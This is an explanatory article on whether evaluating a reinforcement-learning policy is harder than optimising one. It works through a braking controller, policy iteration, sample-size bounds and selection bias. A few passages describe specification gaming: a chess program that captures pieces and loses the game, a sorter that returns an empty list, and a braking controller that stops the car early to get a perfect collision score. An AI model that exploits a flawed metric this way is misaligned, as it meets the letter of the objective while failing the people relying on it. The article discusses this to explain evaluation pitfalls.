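# Policy Evaluation and Policy Optimisation in Reinforcement Learning Safety: Which Is Harder, and What It Means for Deployment

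## Policies, returns and the meaning of evaluation

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which a program makes a series of decisions and learns from numerical rewards which ones work well. Training produces a policy, a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every situation the program may encounter. Such policies play Go, move robot arms and control simulated vehicles. Anyone who wants to use one faces two problems. Policy optimisation means finding a policy that performs well, and policy evaluation means establishing how well a given policy performs. Either can be much harder than the other. Much of the disagreement about which is harder arises because "evaluation" can refer to several different questions.

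### The parts of a decision problem

Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* starts from a loop between an agent, which learns and makes decisions, and an environment, which comprises everything outside the agent. At each time step, the agent receives a description of its situation and picks an action. One step later, the environment returns a reward and a new situation. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that control theorists call the environment a plant and the agent a controller, and speak of costs instead of rewards. In their terms, a learned policy is a learned controller.

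Suppose a learned braking controller takes over whenever a car approaches an obstacle. During each approach, it decides 20 times whether to brake. A smooth stop at the right distance earns a total reward close to 1, a collision earns 0, and other outcomes fall in between. The operator tolerates at most 1 collision per 100,000 approaches.

- State, s: what the controller has to go on when it decides, such as speed, distance to the obstacle and grip of the road.
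- Action, a: brake, or do not brake.
- Reward, r = R(s, a): the number that follows an action.
- Episode, τ = (s₀, a₀, r₀, s₁, a₁, r₁, …): one approach, from the first decision to the last. Another word for this record is trajectory.
- Horizon, T: the number of decisions in an episode, here 20.
- Discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1: the number that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay.
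- Markov decision process (MDP), (S, A, P, R, γ): the whole problem, with its sets of states and actions, its rewards, and the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′.
- Policy, π(a | s): the probability that the controller takes action a in state s.
- Return, G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, up to the horizon: the discounted sum of rewards in one episode.
- Value, J(π) = E[G]: the expected return when π acts and the first state comes from the starting distribution.
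- Action value, Q(s, a) = E[G | s, a, then π]: the expected return after action a in state s, with π in charge from then on.

Discounting favours policies that collect rewards sooner. In Murphy's example with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and as 0.84 after 17. A discount isn't needed when the horizon is fixed and known, and the braking example uses γ = 1. The scale from 0 to 1 isn't restrictive either, since any return with a known minimum and maximum can be put on it by subtracting the minimum and dividing by the range.

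The "Markov" in the name refers to a stronger assumption, that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Sutton and Barto regard this as a restriction on the state rather than on the process, meaning that the state must contain everything about the past that matters for the future. If the braking controller has no reading of brake temperature, the assumption fails, because hot and cold brakes are represented by the same state but stop the car at different distances.

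The probability of an episode is the probability of its first state multiplied, at every step, by the policy's probability of the action and the environment's probability of the next state. An evaluator can usually read the policy's probabilities from the controller's software. The environment's probabilities are unknown, so evaluators use test runs to average over them. Because these probabilities are part of the product, J(π) depends on the operating conditions as well as the policy. It changes when the car moves from dry roads to icy ones, even though the controller stays the same.

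### Questions an evaluation may answer

An evaluator is any person, test rig or program that takes a policy or its behaviour and returns a judgement. The simplest judgement is an estimate of the policy's expected return, J(π). Random testing produces this estimate by running the policy on episodes from its operating distribution and averaging the returns. The usual measure of the estimate's error is the standard error, σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the returns and n is the number of episodes. If returns lie between 0 and 1, σ is at most 0.5, so 10,000 episodes give a standard error of at most 0.005 for any policy.

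Often the evaluator only needs to know whether a policy's value exceeds a threshold k. This can be much easier or much harder than estimating the value precisely. If the braking controller's true value is 0.9 and the threshold is 0.5, a few dozen episodes are enough. With a threshold of 0.899, the evaluator has to detect a difference of 0.001. If σ is 0.1, that gap reaches even two standard errors only after about 40,000 episodes.

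Engineers who have just changed a design usually want to know whether the new policy is better than the old one. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) treats this as a hypothesis test, with the null hypothesis that the new policy is no better than the baseline, and lets the number of trials depend on how close the two are. Telling apart success rates of 45 and 55 per cent takes far more trials than telling apart 35 and 82 per cent. The choice of score also matters. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026) observe in *Beyond Binary Success* that pass-or-fail scoring gives a robot that completes 90 per cent of its task the same success rate, zero, as one that never moves. Their test accepts partial credit and stops as soon as the evidence suffices. On existing records of robot trials, it needed up to 70 per cent fewer trials than tests with a fixed sample size, and up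 to 50 per cent fewer than sequential tests limited to pass-or-fail scores. A comparison can show which of two braking controllers is better, but both may still be bad.

Another measure is the failure probability, the chance that an episode ends in a defined catastrophe. Formally, it is an expected return. *Policy Validation* (Kochenderfer et al., 2022) scores a simulated flight 1 if it ends in a collision and 0 otherwise, so the expected score is the collision probability. The methods that estimate J(π) can therefore estimate the failure probability too, but this is difficult because the probability is usually very small.

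Where a policy fails is a different sort of question, because the answer is a set of situations. In *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) distinguish finding any failure (falsification), finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. They tie the probability estimate to acceptance and certification. An engineer may be able to work out what to fix from one crash in simulation, but a regulator cannot use that crash alone to estimate how often to expect others.

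Kochenderfer and colleagues show where policies fail in a small problem, a system that tells an aircraft to climb or descend when another approaches head-on. They compute the collision probability from every starting state. The optimised policy is quite safe when more than 20 seconds remain, but with very little time left it still collides because the aircraft's acceleration is limited. A simpler rule, with fixed thresholds for time and altitude, carries high risk in a region where the optimised policy does not, when more than 20 seconds remain, the aircraft's own vertical speed is 5 metres per second and the intruder is below. Part of the reason is that the rule ignores vertical speed, a defect that an average collision probability would not have identified.

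### Access to the system

What an evaluator can find out also depends on what it has access to. Zhang (2023) notes in *A New Challenge in Policy Evaluation* that evaluation is straightforward with a simulator, because the evaluator can run the agent many times and average the returns. But in his view, building a faithful simulator is often harder than solving the original problem, and an unfaithful one gives precise estimates of performance in an environment that differs from the real one. For example, the aircraft policy's designers optimised it on the assumption that the aircraft can change its vertical speed by 1 metre per second every second. When they evaluated it with a limit of 0.25 instead, it performed poorly in some states because the aircraft took longer to reach the commanded vertical speed.

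The real system has no such gap, but every trial takes time and money and sometimes damages hardware. Snyder and colleagues report that these constraints often limit robot manipulation evaluations to between 10 and 60 trials, and that researchers often do not report whether their comparisons are statistically valid. Sixty approaches to an obstacle might show that a braking controller is clumsy, but they provide almost no evidence that it meets a limit of 1 collision in 100,000 approaches.

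Sometimes neither is available and the evaluator has only recordings of another policy, called the behaviour policy. Off-policy evaluation estimates a policy's value from such recordings. It needs no new trials and puts nobody at risk, which makes it appealing in medicine. But recordings of cautious drivers who brake early hold little information about a controller that brakes late. Bongers explains that the overlap between the two policies can shrink exponentially as the number of decisions grows. Zhang adds that offline methods rarely come with guarantees of accuracy without restrictive assumptions.

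Evaluating from recordings can also lead to a statistical mistake. Bongers imagines someone who uses a friend's records of a simple game to compare their own strategy with the friend's, and gets two overlapping confidence intervals. Waiting for more games and checking again, the natural next step, invalidates ordinary intervals because the sample size then depends on the results. He recommends a confidence sequence, a wider kind of interval that stays valid however often one checks.

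### Three senses of "harder"

A claim that evaluation is harder or easier than optimisation may concern data, computation or the criterion itself. Difficulty is usually measured in data, meaning the number of simulated, real or recorded episodes needed for a trustworthy answer. Most of the comparisons in later sections use this measure.

Computation can be a burden even when all the MDP's probabilities are known and no data is needed. If the states are listed explicitly, evaluating a policy means solving a system of linear equations, one per state. Finding the optimal policy also takes polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some power of the input's size. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, showed that finding the optimal policy becomes far harder when the agent can only partly observe the state.

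Explicit lists, however, grow very quickly. *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies* (Liberatore, 2011) gives the example of ten coins and ten actions, each of which tosses one coin. The problem can be described in one sentence, but its transition table has more than ten million entries. For compact descriptions, Liberatore proves that deciding whether a policy's expected reward exceeds k is complete for the class PP, whose typical problem is deciding whether at least half of all true-or-false assignments satisfy a logical formula. Deciding whether any policy reaches a given reward is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. PSPACE contains PP, so in this worst-case sense finding a good policy is at least as hard as evaluating one. If the policy must also fit within a given size, the search reduces to guessing a policy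 and checking it with an evaluator. Whether a perfect evaluator would therefore yield a perfect policy is the subject of the next section.

The computation needed for exact evaluation depends on the number of possible histories. With only two outcomes after each braking decision, 20 decisions give 1,048,576 histories, which a laptop can add up. A hundred decisions give about 10³⁰, which is too many to enumerate. These theorems concern exact answers in the worst case, but random testing can approximate J(π) without enumerating histories. For most learned controllers, evaluation is limited more by the available data than by computing time.

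Choosing the evaluation criterion can also be difficult. Sutton and Barto warn against rewarding a chess program for capturing pieces, since it might find a way to capture them and lose the game. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) applied eight simple sanity checks to published reward functions for self-driving cars and found near-universal flaws. They consider the lessons applicable to performance metrics in general. In the braking example, a collision is easy to define, but it is less clear whether a stop is a failure if it injures the passenger's neck, leaves the car a hand's breadth from a pedestrian, or is safe but too abrupt for the driver behind to react. Some failures depend on the order and duration of events, and must be defined in a formal language for time before anyone can count them. Running more episodes gives a more precise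 estimate of the chosen metric but does not fix a flawed one, and a test that reuses the training reward inherits its flaws.

### Why the same policy is easy and hard to judge

Two hypothetical versions of the braking controller both earn 0.9 on average when they avoid a collision, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and 0 when they do not. Version A collides once in 100,000 episodes, which just meets the limit, while version B collides once in 1,000, a hundred times too often. Their values are 0.899991 and 0.8991. After 10,000 episodes each, the standard error of either average is about 0.001, which is precise by most standards but larger than the gap between the two versions. The average return is easy to measure, but it barely reflects the difference in collision rates that matters here.

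Counting collisions works better, up to a point. Version B should collide about ten times in those 10,000 episodes, which is enough to reject it. Version A should have no collisions, but a controller that collides once in 20,000 episodes, five times the limit, would also have none more often than not. A collision-free test therefore cannot show that A meets the limit.

This pattern appears in the aircraft study, in which Kochenderfer and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations and tracked how often each policy told the aircraft to climb or descend, and how often it collided. The frequency of instructions settled quickly, and by that measure the optimised policy and the simple rule looked much alike. The optimised policy was far safer, but it had collided only three times, so the estimate of its collision rate had a relative standard error of 58 per cent. The 95 per cent interval ran from just below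 zero, which is impossible for a probability, to about 6 in 10,000. For rare events, the relative error is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of failures, so runs without a failure do little to reduce it.

One of their exercises happens to match the braking controller's limit. A million simulations with 10 collisions give an estimate of exactly 1 in 100,000, with a relative standard error of 32 per cent. A fast simulator can easily run a million approaches. On a test track, at one approach a minute, day and night, they would take 694 days, and a controller that just meets the limit would wreck about ten cars.

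## Getting a good policy from an evaluator

Suppose an evaluator could judge any braking controller exactly and effortlessly, so that the operator did not have to run a million approaches. With unlimited time, the operator could find the best policy in any finite set by evaluating every policy and keeping the one with the highest score. But the search may take many calls to the evaluator, and how many it needs depends on what the evaluator returns.

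The claim is hard to credit to one author. The method behind it is policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. Eshwar, Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Critics*, credit Bellman with introducing policy iteration and Howard with formalising it. Faccio, Ramesh and colleagues (2022) trained a single value function to evaluate, and so help improve, any deep neural network policy, which is a more modest aim than perfection. *Pushmeet Kohli on DeepMind's plan to make AI systems robust & reliable* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019) is an interview with the researcher who then led DeepMind's work on safe and robust AI. Kohli described optimisation as a fundamental technique for making systems conform to their specifications, but he did not claim that perfect verification would produce a perfect system. Neither did the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety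 research, in its summary of the interview.

### An evaluator that knows the optimal action values

The most generous assumption is that the evaluator returns Q⋆(s, a), the action values of an optimal policy. The claim then holds immediately, because the controller can look up the value of each action in its current state and take the one with the highest value, which is called acting greedily. A braking controller would need two lookups per decision and 40 per approach, with no search or planning.

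Greedy action is optimal here because Q⋆ includes the value of future rewards. At the last decision of an episode, nothing follows, so the action with the highest value is the best. At the decision before that, Q⋆ gives the value of each action followed by the best possible continuation, which a greedy controller will carry out. The same reasoning applies to each earlier decision, back to the first.

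*Large scale learning and planning in reinforcement learning* (Szepesvári, 2021) sketches a proof that acting greedily with respect to V⋆ is optimal in problems with no last decision, where V⋆(s) is the highest expected return that any policy can achieve from state s. An agent that takes one greedy step and then somehow collects V⋆ of the next state gets V⋆(s) in total. Replacing the amount collected at the next state with another greedy step, followed by V⋆ of the state after that, leaves the total unchanged. After n greedy steps, discounting has multiplied the remaining V⋆ term by γⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the greedy policy earns V⋆(s) by itself.

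State values alone would be less convenient, because an agent with only V⋆ has to compute R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V⋆(s′) for each action, which requires a model of where each action leads. The braking controller would have to predict how far the car slides on this particular surface, whereas Q⋆ already accounts for the sliding.

However, whoever built this evaluator had already solved the problem. Szepesvári presents a family of problems in which a perfect evaluator is easy to write down but infeasible to find. In each of them, Q⋆ is a weighted sum of d known features, so the evaluator consists of just d numbers. The same action is right in every state, but it is one of exponentially many, the wrong actions give no information about it, and any informative reward arrives only at the end and is obscured by noise. Any algorithm that reliably finds a good policy in these problems needs a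 number of simulator queries that grows exponentially in d or in the horizon, whichever is smaller.

### Improving one policy at a time

A less demanding evaluator accepts any policy π and returns its action values, Qπ(s, a). It has no information about optimal behaviour. If π is a bad braking policy, Qπ(s, brake) is the value of braking now and following π afterwards.

That is still enough to improve π. Write Vπ(s) for the expected return from state s under π. The policy improvement theorem concerns a second policy, π′, whose action in every state satisfies

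Qπ(s, π′(s)) ≥ Vπ(s).

This condition means that following π′ for one decision and then returning to π never lowers the expected return. By the theorem, switching to π′ permanently never lowers it either, so Vπ′(s) ≥ Vπ(s) in every state. In any state where the one-decision change strictly raises the expected return, the permanent switch does too.

The proof makes the switch one decision at a time:

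Vπ(s₀) ≤ Qπ(s₀, π′(s₀)) = E[r₀ + γVπ(s₁)] ≤ E[r₀ + γQπ(s₁, π′(s₁))] = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²Vπ(s₂)] ≤ … ≤ Vπ′(s₀).

Following π′ for one decision is at least as good as not following it at all. At the next state the same inequality applies, so following it for two decisions is at least as good as for one, and so on.

Policy iteration applies the theorem repeatedly. Each round evaluates the current policy, then switches every state to the action with the highest Qπ. The algorithm stops when no switch raises any value. At that point Vπ(s) equals the highest Qπ(s, a) in every state, which is the Bellman optimality equation. With γ below 1, V⋆ is the only solution to this equation, so the algorithm can stop only at an optimal policy.

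In a small example, a robot serves three docks, A, B and C. At each step it either stays where it is or moves to the next dock, from A to B, from B to C, or from C to A. Staying gives a reward of 1 at A, 0 at B and 2 at C. Moving gives no reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying at C forever is worth 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20. The robot's initial policy is to stay wherever it is.

| Round | Policy at A, B, C | Vπ at A, B, C | Qπ of the other action at A, B, C | Switch |
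|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | stay, stay, stay | 10, 0, 20 | 0, 18, 9 | B to "move" |
| 2 | stay, move, stay | 10, 18, 20 | 16.2, 16.2, 9 | A to "move" |
| 3 | move, move, stay | 16.2, 18, 20 | 15.58, 16.2, 14.58 | none |

In round 1, leaving A looks worthless because, under the current policy, a robot that reaches B waits there forever. The route from A to C becomes worthwhile only after the decision at B changes. Three evaluations are enough to find the best of the eight deterministic policies and prove that it is the best.

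With S states and A actions, this takes at most A^S rounds, because values never fall and at least one rises in each round, so no policy comes up twice. Much better bounds exist. After each round, at most a fraction γ of the gap to the optimum remains, whatever the number of states. If γ = 0.99 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, no value can exceed 100, and 459 rounds are enough to come within 1 of the optimum. Szepesvári cites results by Ye (2011) and Scherrer (2016) showing that the exact optimum is reached in roughly SA/(1 − γ) rounds at most, ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor. With 100 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.99, that is around 40,000 rounds, compared with 4¹⁰⁰ possible policies. This bound grows without limit as γ approaches 1.

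These guarantees depend on evaluating the new policy in every round, because action values for one fixed policy guarantee only one round of improvement. In *Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher*, Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2015) studied programs that learn from a reference policy how to build an output through a series of decisions, such as labelling the words of a sentence one by one. Several earlier algorithms scored an action by taking it and letting the reference policy make the remaining decisions. This gives the action values of the reference policy instead of the learner's.

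Chang and colleagues constructed a seven-state case where this fails. When the reference policy finishes the run, one action leads to a loss of 1 and the other to a slightly larger loss, so the learner picks the first. If the learner finished the run itself, the second action would be far better. They prove that changing a single decision in the resulting policy can improve it by an arbitrarily large margin. Their remedy is to let the reference policy finish some runs and the learner's current policy finish the others.

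### An evaluator that returns a single number

Often the evaluator returns only J(π), a single score for the whole policy, which does not show which decisions lowered it. With 100 states and 4 actions, there are 4¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies, about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰, which is too many to try. But a designer can search locally by changing the action in one state, evaluating again, and keeping the change if J rises. Each of the 100 states has 3 other actions, so there are only 300 changes to try per round.

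Local search cannot stop at a false peak here, meaning a policy that no small change improves although better ones exist, provided that the controller observes the full state and the starting distribution gives every state some probability. This follows from the policy improvement theorem. If π is not optimal, at least one state has an action whose Qπ exceeds Vπ there, since otherwise π would satisfy the optimality equation. By the theorem, switching to that action in that state raises the value there and lowers it nowhere. J is an average of the state values, weighted by the starting probabilities, which are all positive, so J rises too. Every policy that is not optimal can therefore be improved by at least one of the 300 single-state changes. If none of them raises J, the current policy is optimal among all 1.6 × 10⁶⁰, and confirming this takes 301 evaluations, one for the policy itself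 and one for each change.

An evaluator that ranks pairs of policies would work just as well for this search, which uses J(π) only to determine which of two policies is better.

The condition on the starting distribution matters in practice. If the dock robot starts at each dock equally often, J is 10 for the policy of staying everywhere, 16 after the change at B and about 18.1 after the further change at A. If every episode starts at A instead, staying everywhere still scores 10. Moving at A alone lowers the score to 0, because the robot gets stuck at B, and changing B or C alone has no effect, because the robot never reaches them. The search therefore stops at 10, although moving at both A and B would score 16.2.

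Chang and colleagues describe a related failure, in which a learner practises only in states that the reference policy reaches. It never learns to recover from its own mistakes, because the reference policy does not make them. The designer of a braking controller should therefore start some test approaches too fast and too close, even if these are rare on the road.

Partial observation creates false peaks that no choice of starting states removes. Suppose a delivery robot at a junction takes the left or right corridor and then reaches for the left or right shelf. In the left corridor, a parcel worth 10 lies on the left shelf. In the right corridor, a parcel worth 15 lies on the right shelf. The other shelves are empty. The corridors look identical to the robot's camera, so it must choose the same shelf in both. A third of the episodes start at the junction and a third in each corridor. Going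 left and reaching left scores an average of (10 + 10 + 0)/3, or 6.7. Changing only the corridor lowers the score to 3.3, and changing only the shelf lowers it to 5. Changing both raises it to 10, but a search that makes one change at a time and keeps only improvements never reaches that policy. A robot that could tell the corridors apart could improve one change at a time, first by changing the shelf in the right corridor (11.7) and then by changing the corridor (13.3).

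A restricted policy class has the same effect. Chang and colleagues study policies that choose actions using only a state's features, so two states with the same features always get the same action. A neural network with far fewer weights than there are states is similarly restricted, since adjusting a weight to correct the response to one state changes the response to many others. For such problems, Chang and colleagues aim only for local optimality, meaning that no change to a single decision improves the policy. They prove that a search based on single-decision deviations can still need a number of updates that grows like 2^T, where T is the number of decisions, which is about a million for the braking controller's 20 decisions. Most learned controllers combine imperfect sensors with a restricted class, so knowing J(π) exactly supports steady improvement for them but does not guarantee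 the optimum.

### An evaluator that returns pass or fail

The least informative evaluator gives only a pass or fail verdict on each policy. Suppose a share q of the proposals would pass. If failures carry no information about where to look next, the designer needs 1/q proposals on average to get the first pass, and about 3/q to have a 95 per cent chance of at least one.

A combination lock with 20 two-way switches shows how much the form of an evaluator's output matters, even when the evaluator is perfect. The lock has 1,048,576 settings, and only one opens it. With a pass-or-fail evaluator, someone who tries the settings in random order without repeats needs about 524,000 attempts on average. If the evaluator instead returns the number of correct switches, 21 attempts are enough to find the right setting. The first gives a starting score, and each of the other 20 flips one switch to see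 whether the score goes up or down.

The time a blind search takes grows in proportion to the time needed to evaluate each candidate. If one proposed braking controller in 10,000 is acceptable, and evaluating each one takes a million test-track approaches over 694 days, blind search takes about 19,000 years.

The designer can make the search easier in two ways. The first is to keep more of the evaluator's information, by recording a verdict on each episode instead of a single verdict on the whole policy. Averaging these verdicts gives a failure rate, which shows that a controller that collides once in 2,000 approaches is better than one that collides once in 1,000, even though both fail the limit. The second is to raise q through training, because proposals from a well-trained source pass far more often than random ones. If one in ten passes, the designer needs ten evaluations on average.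 A pass-or-fail evaluator is therefore useful as a final filter when the source of policies is already good, but it does little to guide the search when the source is poor.

### When the evaluator makes errors

No real evaluator is exact, and the cost of an error depends on how the search uses it. Take the optimal action values first, and suppose that the evaluator's estimate of Q⋆ is wrong by at most ε in every state and for every action. Greedy action can then go wrong only if the estimates reverse the order of two actions. The chosen action may look better than it is by ε, and the best one may look worse than it is by ε, so the choice costs at most 2ε. An agent that makes such a mistake at every step loses 2ε + γ2ε + γ²2ε + …, which adds up to

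2ε/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the loss is at most 2, out of a maximum value of 100.

In policy iteration, the same error can do much more damage, because it enters again in every round. Let g be the gap between the current policy and the optimum in the worst state. An exact round shrinks g by a factor γ. If the evaluation is wrong by up to ε, the greedy switch can also do harm, and the new gap is at most γg + 2γε/(1 − γ). With the same numbers, a round removes 1 per cent of the gap and may add up to 1.98. Removal and addition balance at

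2γε/(1 − γ)²,

which is 198. Since no policy can be more than 100 below the optimum, this bound guarantees nothing at all. To bring it down to 2, the evaluator's error must be about 99 times smaller. By random testing, where the error falls with the square root of the number of episodes, that takes nearly 10,000 times as many.

An algorithm can still work when its bound guarantees nothing, and approximate methods often do well. But Eshwar and colleagues point out that policy iteration loses its guarantee of steady improvement as soon as the evaluator has to approximate values, even with a simple weighted sum of features. Such methods may diverge or oscillate between poor policies. The usual defence is to change the policy only a little in each round. Szepesvári's comparison supports this. He reports that conservative updates inflate the approximation error in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), while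 a standard method with full greedy updates inflates it in proportion to 1/(1 − γ)². Both also have a factor that depends on the number of features.

Eshwar and colleagues change the evaluator instead. Their method accepts an estimate f of the action values only if, for every state and action, f is no higher than the immediate reward plus the discounted value of f one step later under the current policy. Applying this inequality repeatedly, as in the proof of the policy improvement theorem, shows that f is a lower bound on the policy's true action values. The method also requires that this bound never decrease from one round to the next, and it picks the qualifying estimate farthest from the previous bound. The policy may still get worse for a while, but its value cannot drop below the bounds already established.

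For a safety argument, a lower bound on the policy's performance is more useful than an unbiased estimate, although the bound may be far below what the policy achieves. The proof also requires the inequality to hold in every state. The deep learning version penalises violations but does not prevent them, so the bound tends to hold without being guaranteed. In experiments on inventory control and on balancing tasks such as CartPole, the bound held, and the method matched or beat the algorithms that Eshwar and colleagues compared it with. These are small, classic problems, and it is not yet known whether the bound holds in larger ones.

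Pass-or-fail evaluators have a different weakness, which is that they have to be more accurate when good policies are rarer among the proposals. Suppose that one proposal in a million is acceptable, and that the evaluator passes every acceptable proposal but also passes one bad proposal in 1,000. Out of a million proposals, it passes 1 good one and about 1,000 bad ones. It is wrong about nearly everything it approves, even though it judges 99.9 per cent of bad policies correctly.

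### Picking the highest of many noisy scores

Errors do harm even when they cancel out on average. Suppose that 100 braking controllers all have a true value of 0.899, with a standard deviation of 0.1 per episode, and that an engineer tests each for 100 episodes. Each average is unbiased and has a standard error of 0.01. But the highest of 100 independent, normally distributed estimates is on average about 2.5 standard errors above the truth, so the top-scoring controller will appear to have a value of about 0.924. With 1,000 controllers, the excess is about 3.2 standard errors. The bias arises because the engineer uses the same score to choose the controller and to estimate its value.

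Failure counts have the same problem. Suppose that 1,000 controllers are all as dangerous as version B of the braking controller, and that each completes 10,000 test approaches. Each should collide about ten times, but there is about a 94 per cent chance that at least one will collide no more than twice and so look at least five times as safe as it is.

The same effect disturbs local search on J(π). At the true optimum, none of the 300 single-state changes improves the policy. But if many of them make almost no difference, the highest score among them will probably exceed the current policy's by chance, and the search will move away from the best policy while appearing to make progress.

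Selection bias can also build up inside a training algorithm. Eshwar and colleagues name Q-learning, DQN and DDPG, three widely used methods that use the same estimates to pick the highest-valued action and to evaluate it. Suppose that braking and not braking are equally good, and that each estimate has independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The higher estimate is then too high by 0.0056 on average. If an algorithm bases each decision's estimate on the estimate for the next decision, the excess carries backwards and grows at each step, reaching about 0.11 over 20 decisions on a scale from 0 to 1.

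The remedy is to select a controller using one set of data and evaluate it using another. An engineer can run the selected controller on fresh episodes, and the new average is unbiased because those episodes were not used to select it. Double Q-learning applies the same idea during training, using one estimator to pick the action and an independent one to estimate its value. Eshwar and colleagues report that algorithms derived from it markedly reduce overestimation in practice but still lack rigorous guarantees when values are approximated.

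Despite selection bias, the candidate with the highest score is still the best guess if all candidates have been tested equally thoroughly. If the tests were unequal, the highest score tends to go to a candidate that had few episodes and a lucky run. When the evaluator is a learned model, an optimiser may find policies that score well only because the model overestimates their performance.

### What a perfect evaluator guarantees

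With a finite set of policies and exact scores, the claim establishes that a search for the best policy can succeed, but not that the search is practical. Local search on J(π) needs few evaluations per round, but each has to be precise. If the 100 states are equally likely starting points, returns lie between 0 and 1, and the best available change adds 0.2 to the value of one state, J may rise by as little as 0.002. If returns vary as widely as that range allows, the designer needs about 500,000 episodes per policy for such a difference to reach two standard errors. One round with 301 policies therefore takes about 150 million episodes.

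*A Hierarchy of Policy Learning Problems* (Bastani, Bastani and Chen, 2026) formalises the gap between knowing that a good policy exists and having one. It considers a simple setting in which people of several types each receive a treatment or do not, and a learner has a fixed set of noisy observations for every type and treatment. The paper defines each learning problem by the kind of answer it requires and by a validator, a function that returns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Every problem therefore includes a perfect pass-or-fail evaluator, but the learner cannot call it because its outputs depend on the true treatment effects, which are unknown.

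Bastani and colleagues compare three problems: finding the optimal policy, finding one that beats treating everyone the same, and determining whether such an improving policy exists. Because a guess can be correct by luck, they require algorithms to abstain unless they are confident. Under this requirement, finding the optimal policy is strictly harder than finding an improvement. If a treatment makes only a tiny difference to one type of person, an optimal policy still has to get that type right, which takes very many observations, while an improving policy can ignore it. They also prove that, for algorithms that satisfy a certain monotonicity condition, finding an improving policy can take more data than establishing that one exists. So a hospital could have good evidence that some tailored policy would beat its present one without being able to tell which.

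Even a successful search finds only the policy that is best by the evaluator's criterion. That policy may still not be good enough, since no controller can stop a car on ice in less distance than the tyres allow. The criterion may also be wrong. When Wiblin asked whether it would become possible to formally verify the safety of machine learning systems, Kohli replied that "you can only verify what you can specify", and called specification the more critical problem. Rohin Shah, who writes the Alignment Newsletter, agreed that specification is a major difficulty. He guessed that engineers can write down formal safety constraints for traffic lights, but said that nobody can yet do so for advanced AI systems, where mistakes could be extremely damaging.

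In the discussion below that issue of the newsletter, Shah gave an example from program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a program that meets a formal specification. Students who want a program that sorts a list often specify only that each item in the output must be smaller than the items after it. A program that returns an empty list meets this specification. Similarly, if the evaluator for the braking controller counts only collisions, a controller that stops the car as soon as it detects an obstacle, however far away, may get a perfect score even though the car never reaches its destination.

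## Average performance when the policy can be run freely

Once a designer has settled on a criterion and can run a policy as often as needed, estimating its average return is easy. The number of test episodes needed depends on the precision and confidence required, not on the size of the problem. Finding a good policy generally gets harder as the problem grows, although choosing a good policy sometimes takes less data than estimating how well it performs.

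### Counting test episodes

Suppose that every return lies between 0 and 1, as in the braking example, and that an engineer averages the returns of n independent episodes. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits the chance that this average misses J(π) by ε or more. For any λ > 0, the chance that the average is too high by at least ε is at most

e^(−λnε) · (E[e^(λ(G − J))])ⁿ.

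Hoeffding showed that the expectation in brackets is at most e^(λ²/8) for any return confined to an interval of length 1, whatever its distribution. The bound then becomes e^(−λnε + nλ²/8). It is smallest at λ = 4ε, where it equals e^(−2nε²). The same limit applies to averages that are too low, so the chance of an error of at least ε in either direction is at most 2e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for n gives

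n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the result is 737.8, so 738 episodes are enough to estimate the braking controller's average return to within 0.05 at 95 per cent confidence.

The formula has no terms for states, actions or decisions because the proof uses only each episode's return. Testing a neural network that reads camera images therefore takes the same 738 episodes as testing a lookup table with two rows. The formula requires independent episodes from the operating distribution and a policy that stays fixed during the test.

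Narrowing the margin of error takes many more runs than raising the confidence level. Going from 95 to 99.9 per cent confidence raises the number of runs to 1,521, while narrowing the margin from 0.05 to 0.01 instead raises it to 18,445. A margin of 0.05 is too wide to check a limit of 1 collision in 100,000 approaches.

To test K policies and have all K averages within ε at once, the engineer replaces 2/δ with 2K/δ. Suppose the braking controller makes 20 decisions and may either start braking at one of them and then keep braking, or never brake, which gives 21 policies. With 1,347 episodes each, 28,287 in total, every average is within 0.05 of its true value, and the policy with the highest average is within 0.1 of the best of the 21. If the designer instead allows every fixed sequence of 20 decisions, there are 1,048,576 policies. The number of episodes per policy rises only to 3,511,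 but the total rises to about 3.7 billion.

### The cost of a near-optimal policy

Testing every policy separately is wasteful, since different policies pass through the same states. Theorists therefore usually assume a generative model, a simulator that the learner can put into any state to try any action and observe a random next state. Azar, Munos and Kappen (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, analysed a simple way to use one. The learner draws next states for every state-action pair, estimates the transition probabilities from the frequencies, and solves the resulting MDP as if it were the real one. With S states and A actions, estimating the optimal action values to within ε takes on the order of

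SA · ln(SA/δ) / ((1 − γ)³ε²)

samples. Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, prove that the same order is enough to find a policy within ε of the optimum from every state. They also prove a matching lower bound for learners that fix in advance how many samples each pair receives, after reporting gaps in the proof of a lower bound that Azar and others published in 2013. Learners that choose each query in the light of earlier answers cannot escape the growth either, since the lower bounds for them that Zurek and Chen list are also proportional to SA.

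The number of simulated steps needed to evaluate a policy does not depend on the number of states. Suppose γ = 0.99 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, so that returns can reach 100. Estimating a policy's value to within about 1 then takes 18,445 episodes. Cutting each episode off after 688 steps lowers the estimate by at most 0.1 and gives a total of about 12.7 million steps. By Zurek and Chen's lower bound, finding a policy within 1 of the optimum with 95 per cent confidence takes at least 920 million samples on the hardest problems with a million states and 4 actions.

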